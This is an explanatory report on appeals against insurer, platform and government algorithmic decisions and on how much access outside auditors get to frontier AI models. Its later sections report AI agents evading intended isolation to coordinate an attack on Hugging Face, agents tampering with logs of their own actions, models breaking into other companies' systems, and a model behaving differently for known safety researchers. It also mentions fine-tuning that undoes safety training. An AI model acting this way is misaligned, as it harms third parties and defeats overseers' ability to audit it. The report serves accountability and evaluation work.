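People who appeal probably have stronger cases on average than people who don't, since doctors are more likely to fight a refusal they expect to overturn. The share of all refusals that were wrong may therefore be lower than 80.7%. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the original request, because, as KFF points out, the request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The patient had to wait in either case, but an insurer would fix missing paperwork and bad judgement in different ways.

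How much the appeals process misses depends on the share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would have reversed. Nobody has measured that share, so the table shows the result for four guesses.

| Unappealed refusals that an appeal would reverse | Total reversible refusals | Share that appeals actually reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 million | 100% |
| 10% | 0.74 million | 51% |
| 40% | 1.83 million | 21% |
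| 80.7% | 3.31 million | 11.5% |

Even if only 10% of unappealed refusals would be reversed on appeal, a far lower rate than for appealed ones, the process would miss about half of the refusals it could reverse. Independent doctors could estimate the actual share by reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals. A sample of 400 would give the share to within about five percentage points, and reviewing it would take little work compared with making 53 million decisions a year.

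A low appeal rate can mean that people have given up or that they have little to complain about, and the available comparisons offer no easy way to tell which. In the government-run version of Medicare in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. This is consistent with people who rarely appeal choosing only their strongest cases. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and also the lowest overturn rate (51.0%). Kaiser usually runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and its reviewers may disagree less.

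KFF also collected figures for 2025, which insurers now have to post on their websites. The overturn rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The new reports don't have to include the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the calculation that gave 9.3% for 2024. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate might have rejected every appeal or received none.

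When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In the other two markets, no outside medical review follows automatically. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look at appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will see the ones they reject. That would help explain their higher overturn rate, though the markets also serve different patients with different needs. The automatic review spares patients from having to find out about a second appeal and file it, but it doesn't help with the 88.5% of refusals that are never appealed in the first place.

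### Appeals against removed posts

Appeals can be much cheaper than this. Online platforms use automated systems to find and remove posts that break their rules, and the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, covers what happens when these systems make mistakes. Colorado's General Assembly excluded content moderation from SB 26-189.

Under EU law, a platform that removes a post must give the user a reason, say whether it used automated means and explain how to challenge the decision. The same applies if it leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people, which the user might not otherwise discover. All but the smallest platforms must accept free online complaints for at least six months after the decision, and they can't leave the answer entirely to software. A user who disagrees with the answer can go to a certified dispute body for little or no money, although the platform doesn't have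 to follow that body's decision.

This removes much of the work of learning how to appeal and most of the work of meeting the requirements. A user usually knows what the post said and doesn't need tax records or a doctor's letter to show it. Before the Digital Services Act, appealing could be much harder. Lyons and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Sarah Myers West, who surveyed 519 social media users about moderation by people and software. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never getting a reply. The Act addresses both complaints, but the survey can't show how well platforms now comply.

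The 230 appellants were 44% of the people surveyed. This figure isn't comparable to the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage, because it is a share of people and the Medicare Advantage figure is a share of decisions. A user who lost twenty posts and appealed once would still count as an appellant.

How easy it is to complain also affects what an overturn rate means. The law requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. If complaining takes one click, people will send in hopeless cases along with good ones, and the overturn rate will fall even if the moderation system is no more accurate. A platform that reverses 30% of the removals people appeal could be making more mistakes than an insurer that reverses 80%. As with insurance, the rate can't be applied to decisions nobody challenged.

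The remaining burdens are mostly psychological and depend on what the user has lost. Someone whose joke is removed may just post another. A shopkeeper who sells through her account may find a suspension frightening, particularly if she gets a standard reply and can't speak to anyone. Time matters more to both of them than in most disputes about money. If a platform removes a band's post about a Saturday concert and restores it on Monday, it will count the appeal as a success, even though the post came back too late to draw an audience.

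## Lawyers, unions and campaign groups who contest on others' behalf

A law centre that hears from ten of the 30 job applicants with gaps in their CVs can suspect a pattern that none of them could see alone. The centre also knows the deadlines, has a lawyer who doesn't charge the applicants, and can keep pursuing the case for years after they have found other jobs. If the company ignores its letters, the centre can call a journalist.

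Groups that contest on others' behalf take part in most AI disputes that become public. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people contested AI. By its coding, public-interest groups or groups of workers took part in 39. Affected people took part in 26 and acted alone in only two. In one, Jake Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot misled him about a fare. In the other, a McDonald's customer sued the company, accusing it of collecting voiceprints at a drive-through, and the lawsuit ended in an agreed dismissal. People who contest a system alone and give up rarely make the news, so these figures probably overstate how often affected people have help.

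### One case against hundreds

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, is the classic account of why experience helps in court. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. A rejected job applicant is a one-shotter, and a large employer is usually a repeat player. Repeat players write the forms and contracts, know the officials and have specialists at hand. They can also accept losing a case, because they have many others.

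Part of the advantage of handling many cases is that a lawyer only has to do the initial research once. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 hours to learn how a hiring system works and which laws apply, and then 3 hours for each applicant. One case takes 63 hours, and hardly anyone would pay for that much of a lawyer's time to get a job interview. Thirty cases take 150 hours, or 5 hours each.

Repeat players can also give up money in one case to avoid a ruling that would affect the rest. If changing the scoring would cost the company $500,000 and the applicant looks likely to win, the company could offer him $20,000 to settle. He would be sensible to accept, but the other 29 would gain nothing.

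Galanter suggested that one-shotters could organise and become repeat players themselves, which is roughly what a union or a tenants' association does. This creates a new conflict, because a campaign group that wants a ruling would like the applicant to refuse the $20,000, when he may need the money. Galanter's argument also describes only tendencies, and large organisations do lose, sometimes to a single customer like Moffatt.

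### What helpers do between the refusal and the appeal

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues spoke to 44 people, including applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers, about applying for land in a mostly rural area near Chennai, India, and for affordable housing in two cities near Boston. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, so the study shows how much work it takes to contest a public decision without one. An algorithm might add to that work.

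In the Indian area, families from the Irula, an Indigenous community, apply for a free land deed called a patta, which they need before they can build a house. This takes years. According to the people interviewed, officials often ask for bribes or claim that an application never arrived. Coordinators from a local charity, who are Irula themselves, have learned to deal with this step by step:

- They tell families to date and copy every application, and ask the official to sign the copy at each follow-up meeting.
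- If he still does nothing, they file a request under India's Right to Information Act to find out where the application is.
- They take the bus to the district collector, a senior official who accepts petitions on Mondays with the junior officers in the room.
- As a last resort, the charity's lawyer asks the state's high court to force a decision.

Sometimes the threat of legal action is enough. One village leader ignored the coordinators' requests for working utilities but connected the water immediately once the lawyer stepped in.

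Near Boston, the procedure is more orderly, but applicants can still easily fail it. They generally have ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman had checked on her application for about a decade when she learned that the authority had taken her name off the list. Case managers watch for such letters, and lawyers put people's circumstances into terms the authority will act on. A tenant about to lose her housing might apologise and promise that the problem won't happen again. A lawyer would explain that she is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication, which gives the authority a reason to believe the promise.

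Karusala and colleagues call this work "accompaniment", a term they take from Paul Farmer, a doctor and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and the United States. Farmer used it to mean combining continuous medical care with solidarity and practical help, such as money. The helper learns from the person she is helping and stays until that person considers the task finished.

One mother near Boston won an appeal with her case manager's help and said afterwards, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager understood the reasons for the refusal, so they were still useful. But even though she had won, the mother said she wouldn't appeal again, because as an immigrant she didn't want to bother anybody.

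Acting as a group can protect people as well as persuade officials. Residents of one Indian village said that a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Families therefore often sign letters together. In another dispute, the collector had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because they had no death certificates. The charity's lawyer said that when the women went to his office together and drew press coverage, he issued the cards right away.

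Karusala and colleagues recruited most of the Indian applicants through the charity and some of the Boston ones through lawyers and case managers, so the interviews probably miss people who never found help or found it useless. They also didn't compare success rates with and without help, which makes the interviews better evidence of what the work involves than of how often it succeeds.

There isn't enough of this help for everyone. The Indian coordinators go from door to door and record which documents each family lacks. Lawyers near Boston rely on referrals, and most legal organisations there concentrate on people who are about to lose their homes, so fewer help people whose applications fail. One Boston lawyer was preparing a case against an algorithm that screens tenants for landlords, and looked for plaintiffs by working with housing charities to reach people the tool had rejected. The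 lawyer helped them with their own refusals while testing which applications the tool would accept. This eases the conflict between winning a ruling and helping a client, because the clients get some help even if the lawsuit fails.

### Who gets the evidence

Testing which applications a tool accepts produces evidence, and Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people need this more than they need explanations. He describes five ways in which an attempt to contest a decision can fail:

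- Opacity: the person doesn't know why the system decided against her.
- Explanation without evidence: she knows the reason but can't check it.
- Evidence without a forum: she can show the error but has nowhere to take it.
- A forum without standards: someone hears her appeal but can decide it however he likes.
- Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes.

An applicant who is told only "gap in employment" has an explanation without evidence.

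Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, in areas such as hiring, housing, benefits and policing. He counts a case as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the person suing, a court order or an official finding against the defendant. Full access to evidence means having the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access means having only the outputs or a visible pattern.

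| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 cases with any access, 101 (93%) succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. In the one success without access, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in response to a public outcry rather than proof of an error. The six failures with full access all concerned online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He concludes that to succeed, a person needs both evidence and a claim that the law recognises.

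Two of the cases show the value of evidence from many people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup. By comparing applicants' results, it could show that the hiring software filtered out people over 55. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, lost his case over his score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. He had no one else's score to compare with his own.

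More detailed explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among resolved cases with evidence, 94% succeeded where the organisation had given a detailed explanation, 92% where it had given a partial one and 94% where it had given none. The challenge failed in all four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence.

### How far to trust the 93%

One success in 11 is compatible with a true rate from almost 0% to about 41%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Selection might explain it, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people drop cases when the evidence is weaker than they hoped, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. Stewart acknowledges all this and doesn't claim that access causes success.

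Some of the people complaining may have had no evidence because their cases ended early, rather than the reverse. Three of the failures without access are Uber and Lyft drivers' cases that ended because of arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private process outside the courts. Another two are complaints by EPIC, a privacy group, on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action.

The coding also favours the result. Stewart coded borderline cases as partial access if the person could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as no access if the claim was general. This matters because people with specific claims tend to have better cases anyway. He did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his coding of access matched in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree.

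The finding about explanations is weaker than it looks, because when over 90% of cases succeed without a good explanation, a better one can hardly raise the rate. Explanations may also matter earlier, by helping people realise they have a case. Stewart's sample includes only people who had already begun to contest. Opacity was the main obstacle in just 7% of his cases, presumably because people who don't know that software judged them don't sue. His results still support the more modest claim that an explanation often isn't enough.

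Some of the numbers don't match. One table has 120 resolved cases and 10 failures without access to evidence, while another has 121 and 12. The full list of cases in the appendix contains 38 without access, not 28. In that list, 94 of the 101 resolved cases with access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 14 without, so cases with access still succeeded far more often. More worryingly, Stewart names disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access to evidence, but his list records all three as having had none.

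Another mismatch bears directly on intermediaries. The main text says that government agencies and public-interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. The appendix shows 85 out of 89:

| Who brought the case | Resolved cases | With evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 34 | 34 | 100% |
| Public-interest groups, unions and academics | 55 | 51 | 93% |
| Private lawyers and people representing themselves | 32 | 23 | 72% |

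The four cases that the main text omits all failed. Agencies can often compel a company to hand over records, and a campaign group can pay an expert to read them. But both choose their cases, and may choose those where evidence is easy to get. Stewart proposes a right to test a system with altered inputs without suing first.

### How institutions push back

Operators, developers and governments often respond to challenges before there is a verdict. Pi and colleagues looked at challenges by affected individuals, public-interest groups, groups of workers, and regulators, and found six kinds of response. They included regulators because regulators sometimes lack the power to enforce their decisions.

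| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that only its customers make hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose home care had increased, although nearly half had lost substantial hours |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
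| Defend the system | The UK's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" and "dependable" |
| Keep information secret | Confidentiality agreements kept elected officials in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data centre |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon kept monitoring its French warehouse staff while it appealed against a fine |

Courts rejected the arguments of both Workday and Clearview, and a repeat player can withstand such losses. But the companies' opponents had to spend time and money answering those arguments, and the case against Workday, which began in 2023, is still unresolved.

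Pi and colleagues identify five factors that help people win a dispute: a concrete harm with an obvious culprit, a coalition that makes the harm visible, an alternative the institution can easily adopt, a body that can enforce a decision, and a good framing of the problem. Nearly all of these were present in the UK in August 2020, after an algorithm lowered almost 40% of A-level grades. Students protested and threatened legal action, and the government switched to teachers' assessments within days. Campaigners against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro also had a coalition and publicity, but the authorities had already invested in the system, and a court let it continue on grounds of public security.

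Two disputes over data ended differently because of enforcement. Authors who sued Anthropic in the US for using pirated books to train its AI obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. Clearview has largely avoided paying €95.7 million in fines from data protection authorities in the EU, where it has no office or assets to seize.

Unions can put pressure on employers by striking, which most campaign groups cannot do. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and returned in September with a contract that limits how studios use AI. An employer's existing commitments to others can limit what workers achieve. Protests by Google's staff helped end its work on Project Maven, a US military programme. They did not stop Project Nimbus, a cloud computing deal with the Israeli government, because the contract prevents Google from withdrawing.

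According to Pi and colleagues, strength in one factor can't make up for a lack of another, so a large coalition won't help much if nobody can enforce the result. This fits their 43 cases, but they derived the factors from those same cases, which they chose for variety and public visibility. Researchers would need to test the claim on other disputes, preferably including some that the press didn't cover.

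### Fourteen years in Idaho

According to Pi and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Idaho's health department in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, over a formula that set people's budgets for care under Medicaid. Some people had lost part of their budgets and couldn't find out why. When they asked how the formula worked, the state claimed it was a trade secret.

The plaintiffs couldn't show that the formula was wrong without seeing it, so they argued instead that Idaho had denied them due process, the US constitution's requirement that a government follow a fair procedure before it takes a benefit away. They said the state had given them no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. They could win on this point without finding a mistake in the arithmetic, and the state's secrecy now helped their case, because people can't properly dispute a calculation they aren't allowed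 to see.

Teachers in Houston took the same approach against a secret formula that their school district used to evaluate them. Their union sued in 2014, and three years later the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't challenge.

Idaho also settled in 2017, promising to replace the formula and improve people's rights to appeal, but it didn't keep the agreement. In March 2025, a court held the department in contempt and appointed a special master, an outside official who supervises compliance. The state still hadn't finished carrying out the agreement in 2026. The plaintiffs had spent five years getting the settlement and about nine more trying to get what it promised. Few people could pursue a case for that long by themselves while also arranging their own care.

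In 2016, an algorithm called RUGS sharply cut home care hours for nearly half of the people in an Arkansas Medicaid programme. Legal aid groups sued. The state argued that people had to go through its own appeals process before going to court, but lost that argument. The case moved faster once the state had to hand over records showing that the algorithm ignored some medical conditions and assigned too few hours. A court struck the algorithm down, and in 2019 the state replaced it with another tool.

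But Arkansas had also offered exceptions to individual plaintiffs while resisting a review of the whole system, much as the employer might offer one applicant $20,000. The legal aid groups kept suing after the replacement, and in 2023 they won damages and a promise that the state would explain any future cuts in detail.

Stewart lists both lawsuits as successes with full access to evidence. His definition allows this because it doesn't depend on whether the defendant did what it had agreed to do. In Idaho, the plaintiffs got past the first four kinds of failure in his taxonomy, then spent years stuck at the fifth.

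## What auditors and outside researchers are allowed to see

The Idaho plaintiffs sued over a formula the state wouldn't show them. Most people who audit AI systems have no lawsuit to bring, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an audit can prove less when auditors can only send prompts and read the outputs. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the most advanced private models mostly had this "black-box" access. The paper compares it to evaluating a program without reading its source code. It recommends that auditors state what access they had, and that they get more when the stakes call for closer scrutiny.

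### Six levels of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new chatbot would help someone write malware. What she can find out depends on what she has:

| Access | A question she can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as conversations that users post | Has the chatbot ever written malware for someone? | How often does it do so? |
| Query access | How often does it comply with 1,000 test requests? | Would a request that nobody thought of succeed? |
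| Internal scores and reasoning traces | How close did it come to complying when it refused? | Is the reasoning it wrote down what produced the answer? |
| Model weights | Can a little extra training bring back an ability that safety training hid? | Where did it learn to write malware? |
| Training and deployment records | Did malware get through the filters on the training data? | Why did the company launch it despite a bad test result? |
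| Staff interviews | What did the team know when it approved the launch? | Are the staff remembering correctly and telling the truth? |

An auditor with query access can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but only on the kinds of requests the auditor tries. If none of 1,000 requests produces malware, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, provided that the requests resemble the ones people will send. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

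*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access than Casper and colleagues are, because such access gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

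Internal scores include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a chatbot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a malware request with "Sure" instead of a refusal, an auditor who could only read replies would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With log-probabilities, she could read the probability from a single attempt.

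Many models generate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can help an auditor tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. However, Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached them.

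Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An auditor who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). In several studies, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Outsiders can get some of this benefit without the weights, because attacks that researchers developed on openly available models have also worked on private ones, including GPT-4.

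Auditors can use records to learn how a model came to be the way it is. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use records of the developer's own tests to focus on what the company hasn't checked.

But auditors need someone to explain the records. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

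Interviews can also mislead auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In interviews and informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Test scores suggested that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right, but an auditor with only the staff estimates might have expected much faster progress.

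### Why developers hold back

Developers worry mainly about security. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and gradients show how changing its weights or inputs would change that answer. Someone who can see both may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues also mention that an auditor's notes on getting past a safety filter would help criminals if the notes leaked, and that a dishonest auditor could misuse a version of the model without safeguards.

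Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can run most deep tests without being able to copy the model. Auditors could send tests to the developer's servers through an interface, perhaps after developing them on a mock model. Those who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. The interface is the harder part because an expert can work out the model's weights from some harmless-looking numbers. Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet settled how to make the interface both flexible and secure.

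Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Financial auditors see their clients' secrets under confidentiality agreements and professional rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who work for several developers could still unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

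While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, but because the code reveals little about what a model has learned, there is reason to show auditors the weights and training data.

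Of the reasons for limiting auditors' access, privacy is the hardest to answer. The best evidence of how a chatbot treats people is their conversations with it, but users haven't agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. Some tools let outsiders run calculations on data they can't see, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before developers can rely on them at scale.

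Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage the risks. They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside tests. The second argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has only shown that it considers that much access worthwhile.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU

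The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers of models like those behind chatbots. Developers who sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", and the Code doesn't specify what evaluators should get in each case. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap:

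| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Prompts and outputs | Basic facts, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 ("the state of the art") | Also some internal scores, and fine-tuning | Also the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A model with much greater abilities |
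| AL3 ("more innovative") | Also full activations and gradients | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | A launch that depends on the results |

The match between these levels and the Code's terms is their own interpretation. If the European Commission adopted it, a developer could satisfy the Code at AL1 with little more than assurances about its own tests. OpenAI once gave METR an assurance of this kind, saying that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can't tell from such a statement whether the internal tests were any good.

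The Code is more precise about time and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, developers often keep changing a model until its release, so evaluators who start a month early to get more time may test a different version from the one the public gets.

### Who gets to look

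Evaluators who have an agreement with a developer usually see the most. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, raw reasoning traces and a wide range of unpublished information. Each company could redact what it had shared. It could also withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its information, so readers can't conclude anything from a company's absence from such a report.

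In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove certain information, including customer data and details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

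Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's staff can share almost all information with METR's team, but not user data, legal material or details of model architecture.

Government institutes don't necessarily get more access than private evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

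Academics mostly study released products and models with public weights. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also gives them a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as risks to elections or children. A platform can object that sharing the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The procedure for requesting internal data only opened in October 2025. Researchers can also request data that is already public, but some platforms have made even this difficult. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such requests. Article 40 could help a researcher study how a platform's algorithm removes posts, but not how a developer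 tested an unreleased chatbot.

Researchers who test chatbots without an agreement can lose their accounts, because a request for malware looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. In 2024, a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbour" to protect them. Companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would need a way to recognise genuine researchers, and the group suggested they could leave this to trusted bodies such as universities. A safe harbour would make query access safer, but it wouldn't give researchers access to weights or records.

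Journalists have no agreed access, so they depend on public traces and people willing to talk. These can be enough to show that something happened. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Explaining why the agents did it would require their transcripts.

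### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers did get transcripts after an earlier incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

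They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The extra visits gave the investigators a much more complete set of transcripts. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in, so agents that had used the message board without joining the attack could easily have been missing. Before the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board and shared nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded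 that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). At an average of one million tokens each, reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. The investigators found no sign that the agents had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

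Other things were out of reach:

- They couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read what it had done, but not test whether it would do the same again.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary.
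- Some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but more skilful tampering might not be visible in a transcript.
- OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover similar behaviour during training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

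OpenAI could also redact unpublished information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers at least know that they have to trust it on this.

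A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigation as an assessment of model behaviour and says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, so the public mostly has OpenAI's account of the questions METR couldn't examine.

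Anthropic offered METR broader terms in September for an investigation that would initially last eight weeks, after Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff could share confidential information. The wider period matters because a developer can overlook things in its own records. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three incidents, then found that it had missed a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident.

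### When the answer depends on who asks

A model may also behave slightly differently for an auditor than for everyone else. *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reports this finding. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude received each identity through an email address and a short note about the user, which Anthropic's coding agent can pass on in normal use.

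With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These differences are small, but they were larger for some individuals, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. With her, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. The five identities with the largest overall effect were all AI safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities.

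Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had one of the two largest effects. The investigation relied on a different company's model, so this doesn't show that his name influenced it. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, another developer's model, safety researchers again dominated the top ten, but they were different people.

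An auditor who works under her own name may therefore measure something slightly different from what the public gets, though the difference won't necessarily make the model look safer than it is. On average, Claude refused borderline requests about as often for well-known people in AI as for anyone else. But it gave substantive help to Askell 8 points more often than to ordinary users, and to the linguist Emily Bender 13 points less often. The tasks were short and artificial, so the effect on a long audit could be larger or smaller.

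Reasoning traces wouldn't have exposed the problem. In the main experiment, the user's identity came up in Claude's reasoning in under 1% of trials. Some mentions may have been lost because Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of that reasoning, whereas METR has had raw traces from Anthropic. Even so, in a comparison of 24 models, the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the user far less often than many older ones, but their answers still shifted.

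The simplest precaution is to run each test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and compare the results. This could be difficult for auditors inside a company if its tools pass their names to the model. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objects that checking random interactions doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

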